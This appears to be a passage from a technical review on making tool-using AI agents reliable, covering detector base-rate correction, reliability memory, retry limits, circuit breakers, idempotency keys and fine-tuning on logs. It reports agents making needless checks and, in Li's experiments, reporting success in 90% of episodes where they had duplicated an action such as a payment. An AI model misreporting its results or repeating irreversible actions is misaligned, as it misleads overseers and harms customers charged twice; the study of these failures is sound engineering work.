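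corrected odds = reported odds × (odds of a fault in use ÷ odds of a fault in training)

Suppose 40% of results were bad in training and 1% are bad in use. The odds of a bad result were 0.40/0.60 = 0.667 in training and are 0.01/0.99 = 0.0101 in use, so the correction multiplies the reported odds by 0.0152. If the detector reports a 60% chance that a result is bad, the reported odds are 1.5 and the corrected odds are 0.0227, a probability of about 2.2%.

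| Detector's report | Corrected for a 1% fault rate |
|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2% |
| 78% | 5.1% |
| 87% | 9.2% |
| 99.9% | 94% |

With a break-even rate of 5%, the agent should therefore check a result only when the detector reports about 78% or more. The correction leaves strong evidence convincing but takes away most of the force of weak evidence. A higher penalty for checking lacks this advantage, because it discourages both justified and needless checks.

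The correction requires calibrated scores. About 60% of the results that the detector scores at 60% under training conditions should actually be bad. If the true share is 80%, the corrected probability is 5.7% instead of 2.2%, and the agent should check after all.

Faults also have to look the same in training and deployment. An injected fault that shifts a price by 25% may be easier to spot than a real price that is a day old. The detector's score then means something different in deployment, and changing the base rate doesn't fix that. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* offers a partial remedy by dividing each class into subclasses and allowing their proportions to change. For tools, the subclasses might be stale, partial and altered results. This can handle a different mix of familiar faults, but not a kind of fault that was missing from training.

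Saerens and colleagues give a procedure for estimating an unknown deployment fault rate from unlabelled results. It starts with the training rate as its estimate, uses the estimate to correct every score, takes the average corrected score as the new estimate, and repeats the last two steps until the estimate stops changing. In one experiment, they trained a neural network on two equally common classes and tested it where one class made up 10% of cases. The procedure estimated that class's share at 14.7%, and accuracy rose from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% achieved with the true rate.

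The estimates were biased towards the training rate, and the experiments included no rate below 10%. A similar bias could matter a great deal for rare faults. If the procedure estimated a rate of 5% when the true rate was 1%, a reported fault probability of 60% would be corrected to 10.6% instead of 2.2%, and the agent would still make the needless check.

The formula needs an explicit probability, which an agent's policy doesn't provide. An agent that checks 60% of its results doesn't necessarily believe that 60% of them are wrong. Developers therefore need a separate detector, such as the classifier that Yang and colleagues trained on models' internal activity. They also need software that acts on the detector's corrected score.

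### Reliability information in the prompt

Developers can also give the agent reliability information directly. Bayesian Tool Memory, the source of Bench2Robust's recovery hints, does this in several steps:

1. The untrained model attempts the training tasks several times with injected faults. For each tool and type of error, software counts the episodes that still succeeded (α) and those that failed (β). The estimated chance of recovery is α/(α + β), so 12 successes and 8 failures give 60%.
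2. The software makes similar estimates for switching from one tool to another. These are less certain, because each rests on only 6 to 20 cases.
3. Developers write a map of fallback tools, with notes on how their results differ. For example, a tool that lists all of a customer's orders can replace one that looks up a single order, but returns only summaries.
4. They add rules for recovery. The agent should retry at least once, confirm after switching tools that it has every field it needs, and hand the task to a person only after retries and alternatives fail.
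5. The software puts all of this into the system prompt. After an error, the agent compares the estimated chances of recovering by retrying and by switching.
6. When an episode ends, the software can add its success or failure to the counts, and the next episode starts with the updated estimates. The model's weights do not change.

Chen and colleagues tested parts of this memory separately on the untrained 4B model, with faults on 40% of calls.

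| Memory in the prompt | Success with faults |
|---|---|
| None | 23.2% |
| Learned statistics alone | 24.9% |
| Fixed rules and fallback map, uniform statistics | 33.7% |
| Fixed rules and fallback map, learned statistics | 37.8% |
| Fixed rules and fallback map, uniform statistics updated between episodes | 40.8% |
| Fixed rules and fallback map, learned statistics updated between episodes | 41.6% |

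The rules and fallback map helped far more than the statistics did on their own. Updating the statistics between episodes added seven points, and it then made little difference whether they had started from training data or uniform values. The test set of 1,339 tasks included the tasks used to learn the statistics, and each figure is a single estimate with no measure of random variation.

The updates also relied on the benchmark's success labels for each task. Deployed systems rarely have such labels, and an agent's own report of success is a poor substitute. The recovery estimates mix the effect of an error with the difficulty of the task, so a tool used mainly in hard tasks will appear to have a low recovery rate.

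The benefit depended on the type of fault. On the separate set of held-out tasks, the memory raised the untrained model's success by 18 to 25 points after timeouts, rate limits, server errors and garbled responses. When the fault was an altered number, the memory lowered success from 33.8% to 29.2%.

Chen and colleagues tested the memory only for recovery from faults, and it is poorly suited to reducing needless checks of reliable tools. It records nothing about successful calls, so a thousand correct results would leave its estimates unchanged. Its rules also call for more checking, and they increased token use on clean tasks.

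To reduce needless checks, an agent's memory would have to record how many verified results from each tool were right and how many were wrong. If an agent starts with the Beta(4, 6) expectation from the earlier example, a record of 5 wrong results in 500 from earlier tasks would lower its estimated fault rate from 40% to 1.8%. But the agent may ignore the record, as agents largely ignored the reliability labels on search results. *Calibrate-Then-Act* suggests that training with such estimates in the prompt would help.

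Information that appears only after an error avoids the drawbacks of a longer prompt when tools work. Woo and colleagues built error notes into the software that runs the model, and these notes had no statistically detectable effect on ToolMaze tasks without faults. But the software had to infer the kind of error from its wording. It gave the right advice on only 29.8% of ToolMaze's explicit errors, the wrong advice on 3.9%, and none on the rest.

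### Retry limits and circuit breakers

Ordinary software can take over many retry decisions, so that they no longer depend on the fault rate the agent learned to expect. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents built on small models, retries only after rate limits and transient errors, never after rejected credentials or an invalid request.

Retry software usually waits longer after each failure so that it doesn't overload a struggling service. *HiveMind* (2026), a scheduler for many agents running at once, calculates the delay before retry k as

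min(d_max, d_base × 2ᵏ + a random amount between 0 and d_base)

With a base delay of one second and k starting at zero, the waits are one to two seconds, then two to three, then four to five, up to the maximum. The random part keeps many agents from retrying at the same moment. HiveMind hides these errors from the agent, which receives only a slower reply. This could help an agent that becomes overcautious after its first timeout, since fewer timeouts would reach it.

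Automatic retries hidden from the agent are dangerous when a call changes something. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested agents on simulated services such as billing, email and software deployment. An agent succeeded if it completed every required action without doing any of them twice. Hidden retries cut the success rate from 72% to 50%. Developers should therefore limit them to calls that only read data or that the service can safely repeat.

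Limits can cover more than retries. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) describes separate budgets for retries, new plans, substitute tools, switches to another model, waiting time and cost. When a budget runs out, the system accepts a reduced result, asks a person for help or stops. These budgets limit the time and money an overcautious agent can waste, though a tight budget may also prevent useful checks.

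A limit works only if the program reaches the code that enforces it. In one test from *Token Budgets* (2026), a model sometimes wrote badly formatted tool calls, which the service rejected. The agent framework used up its internal retries before its limit on steps could take effect, and none of the ten runs finished. Counting every attempt at the point where the program contacts the model or tool avoids this problem.

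Software can also intercept repeated calls. *ToolMATH* (2026) stores each tool result and, when the model makes an identical call, returns the stored copy with a reminder not to repeat calls. This is harmless for a calculator, but a stored copy of a stock level or of a file the agent has just edited could be out of date, and the agent could mistake it for independent confirmation. The software should discard stored results after a relevant change and keep results only briefly if others can change the underlying data.

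A circuit breaker handles persistent faults. It is normally closed and lets calls to a service through. After sustained errors it opens and blocks further calls. After a cooling-off period it lets a test call through and closes again if the call succeeds. The breaker's state can show the agent that the service is down, so the agent doesn't have to infer this from repeated failures using an exaggerated estimate of how often tools break.

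Chance failures rarely trip a well-set breaker. If calls fail independently 2% of the time, the chance that three given consecutive calls all fail is eight in a million. But real failures cluster, so a short burst of rate limits could open the breaker and make a working service unavailable for a while. A breaker that counts error codes also can't detect silent faults.

### Checking whether an action took effect

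When a tool call to make a payment or send an email times out, the agent needs to know whether the action has already happened. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, August 2026) describes a wrapper, a layer of software around each tool call, that looks for the action's effect before repeating it.

The wrapper sends each action with an idempotency key, a label that lets a service recognize a repeated request and carry it out only once. If the service clearly reports success or failure, the wrapper passes that report to the agent. If the outcome is unclear, the wrapper waits and then reads the service's current state. It reports success if the effect is present and repeats the action with the same key if the effect is absent. If the outcome is still unclear, the wrapper may wait and check again, up to a set limit.

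Mansoor and colleagues tested the wrapper with a Gemini Flash-Lite model on two simulated tasks, activating a customer and recording an invoice. They ran 25 episodes per version at each of three fault levels, with timeout rates of 5%, 20% and 35% alongside other faults.

| Task and fault level | Success, baseline | Success, wrapper | Runs with duplicates, baseline | Runs with duplicates, wrapper |
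|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Customer, medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Customer, high | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice, low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Invoice, medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
| Invoice, high | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

The baseline was weak because its prompt told the agent to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. The comparison therefore shows that the wrapper is better than blind retrying, but not that it improves on a careful agent. In a separate test on the customer task, a version that checked but never retried succeeded about 80% of the time, compared with 72% for the full wrapper and 58% for the baseline. Mansoor and colleagues regard the two versions with checks as comparable and conclude that checking accounts for most of the benefit.

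The wrapper waits and makes extra reads when an outcome is unclear, and developers have to write a separate test of success for each kind of action. Mansoor and colleagues do not report how much time or how many tokens the wrapper adds, and they did not test it in runs without faults. Its design suggests that it would add little in ordinary use, since it makes no extra read after a call that reports success. If 1% of calls time out, it adds roughly one read per hundred calls. Because it does not check reported successes, it would miss cases where a service reports success after completing only part of an action.

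Checking first can also fail when the original request is still being processed. Li found that leading models, when told to perform an action exactly once, duplicated it in only 0.5% of episodes where it had succeeded but the reply was lost. When the request was still being processed, they duplicated it in 56% of episodes, because they checked, found no sign of the action and sent the request again.

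Li proves that checking alone cannot solve this problem unless there is a known limit on how long a request can take. Suppose a payment request times out and the account shows no payment. If the request was lost, the agent must send it again to complete the task. If the request is only slow, sending it again will charge the customer twice. The agent sees the same thing in both cases, so any policy that always completes the payment when a request is lost will sometimes charge the customer twice when a request is slow.

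Idempotency keys prevent most duplicate actions if the service honours them. When Li changed the simulated services so that every action accepted a key, agents supplied a key in 98% of episodes, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left out the key on the first attempt or changed it on a retry.

Software should manage these keys, because some models handle them unreliably. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key for a timed-out request and also showed it an invalid one. The model reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the invalid key was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models chose the valid key every time.

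### Why irreversible actions still need checks

A low fault rate justifies skipping a check only if a mistake would do little harm. In the earlier example of a large payment, a check was worthwhile at any fault rate above 0.1%. Showing with 95% confidence that a tool's fault rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 verified results with no faults, and few developers will have that much evidence for each tool. Until they do, the agent should keep confirming the amount and the recipient before it pays.

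Correcting a mistake may not remove the harm. Li counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate because the customer was still charged twice. An email or a public announcement may be impossible to take back.

*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter rule than minimizing expected cost. The software considers every state of the outside services that fits the evidence, and blocks any action that would cause a prohibited effect in at least one of them, however unlikely that state is. It uses probabilities only to choose among the remaining actions. An error in the estimated fault rate therefore can't make a prohibited action acceptable, provided the list of possible states is complete.

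This rule leaves some tasks unfinished. In simulations by Zhu and colleagues, the best recovery programs could confirm a safe completion in only 28 of 37 cases. A rule this strict makes sense for payments and deletions, but applying it to every search or file read would bring back the excess caution that developers are trying to remove.

### Fine-tuning on production logs

Developers who can change the model's weights could fine-tune it on logs of its actual use, where faults occur at their real rate. This resembles a final training phase at realistic fault rates, but with real faults instead of simulated ones. No published experiment seems to have tested whether this fine-tuning reduces needless checks.

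If developers train the model to imitate its own logs, it will also imitate the needless checks in them. To prevent this, they can group the checks by situation, estimate how often each group changes an outcome, and remove the groups below the break-even rate. Deleting every check that found nothing would remove useful ones too, because at a 1% fault rate even a well-judged check of a suspicious result usually finds nothing wrong. A model trained only on successful checks might not learn when to make them.

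The logs also need reliable labels. In Li's experiments, agents reported success in 90% of the episodes in which they had duplicated an action. A developer who kept every run the agent called successful would train the model on many of those mistakes, and silent faults are even harder to label.

Recoveries would still be scarce in the logs, since about 90% of ten-call tasks contain no fault at a 1% fault rate. Fine-tuning on ordinary successes alone could leave the agent almost unable to handle errors, as happened to the model trained to imitate clean examples in AgentRobustBench. Developers should keep the good recoveries in the training set and test the new model with injected faults before deploying it.

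The logs also depend on the software around the agent. If a wrapper hid most timeouts, the logs will contain few of them, and the model's updated fault estimates will be accurate only while that wrapper stays in place.

### When reliability changes

An agent corrected for a 1% fault rate can check too few results if the rate rises. Suppose an outage makes 40% of results wrong, while the software still corrects the detector's scores for a 1% rate. When the detector reports a 60% chance of error, that score is now accurate, but the software lowers it to 2.2% and skips the check. In the earlier example, acting on that result loses 12 units on average, compared with one unit for a check.

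The estimate changes slowly after a long record of good results. If a tool has 5 wrong results in 500 and its fault rate then jumps to 40%, it takes about 57 more verified results for the overall error rate to pass 5%. An average over only the 50 most recent verified results would pass 5% after about eight checks, because three wrong results are enough to bring it to 6%. The shorter record also gives false alarms, since a tool with a steady 1% fault rate has three or more errors in about 1.4% of sets of 50 results.

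Because a missed fault does much more harm than a needless check, the software should raise its estimate of the fault rate quickly and lower it slowly. Saerens and colleagues recommend testing whether the rate has changed before correcting for it, because they found that adjusting a classifier unnecessarily made it slightly less accurate. It makes sense to wait for such a test before relaxing checks, but waiting for statistical certainty during a suspected outage could be harmful.

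Tools can also fail together, for example when several depend on the same database. Zhu and colleagues treat failures as independent by default, and correlated failures need a separate joint model. If software estimates each tool's fault rate separately, an outage in one tool will not make the software more cautious with others from the same provider.

An agent can also remain too cautious about a tool after an outage ends. In Bayesian Tool Memory, a run of failed episodes would lower the tool's estimated chance of recovery, so the agent might switch to another tool at the next error. The estimate would rise only if later episodes included an error with that tool and still succeeded. A circuit breaker avoids this problem because it tests the service again after a cooling-off period.

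Silent faults need a similar test, because an agent that has stopped checking a tool gets no further evidence about it. Software can verify a small random sample of results, even from tools with a long record of reliability. At 10,000 calls a day, a 2% sample gives 200 verified results, which would include about two errors if the fault rate is 1% and ten if it is 5%.
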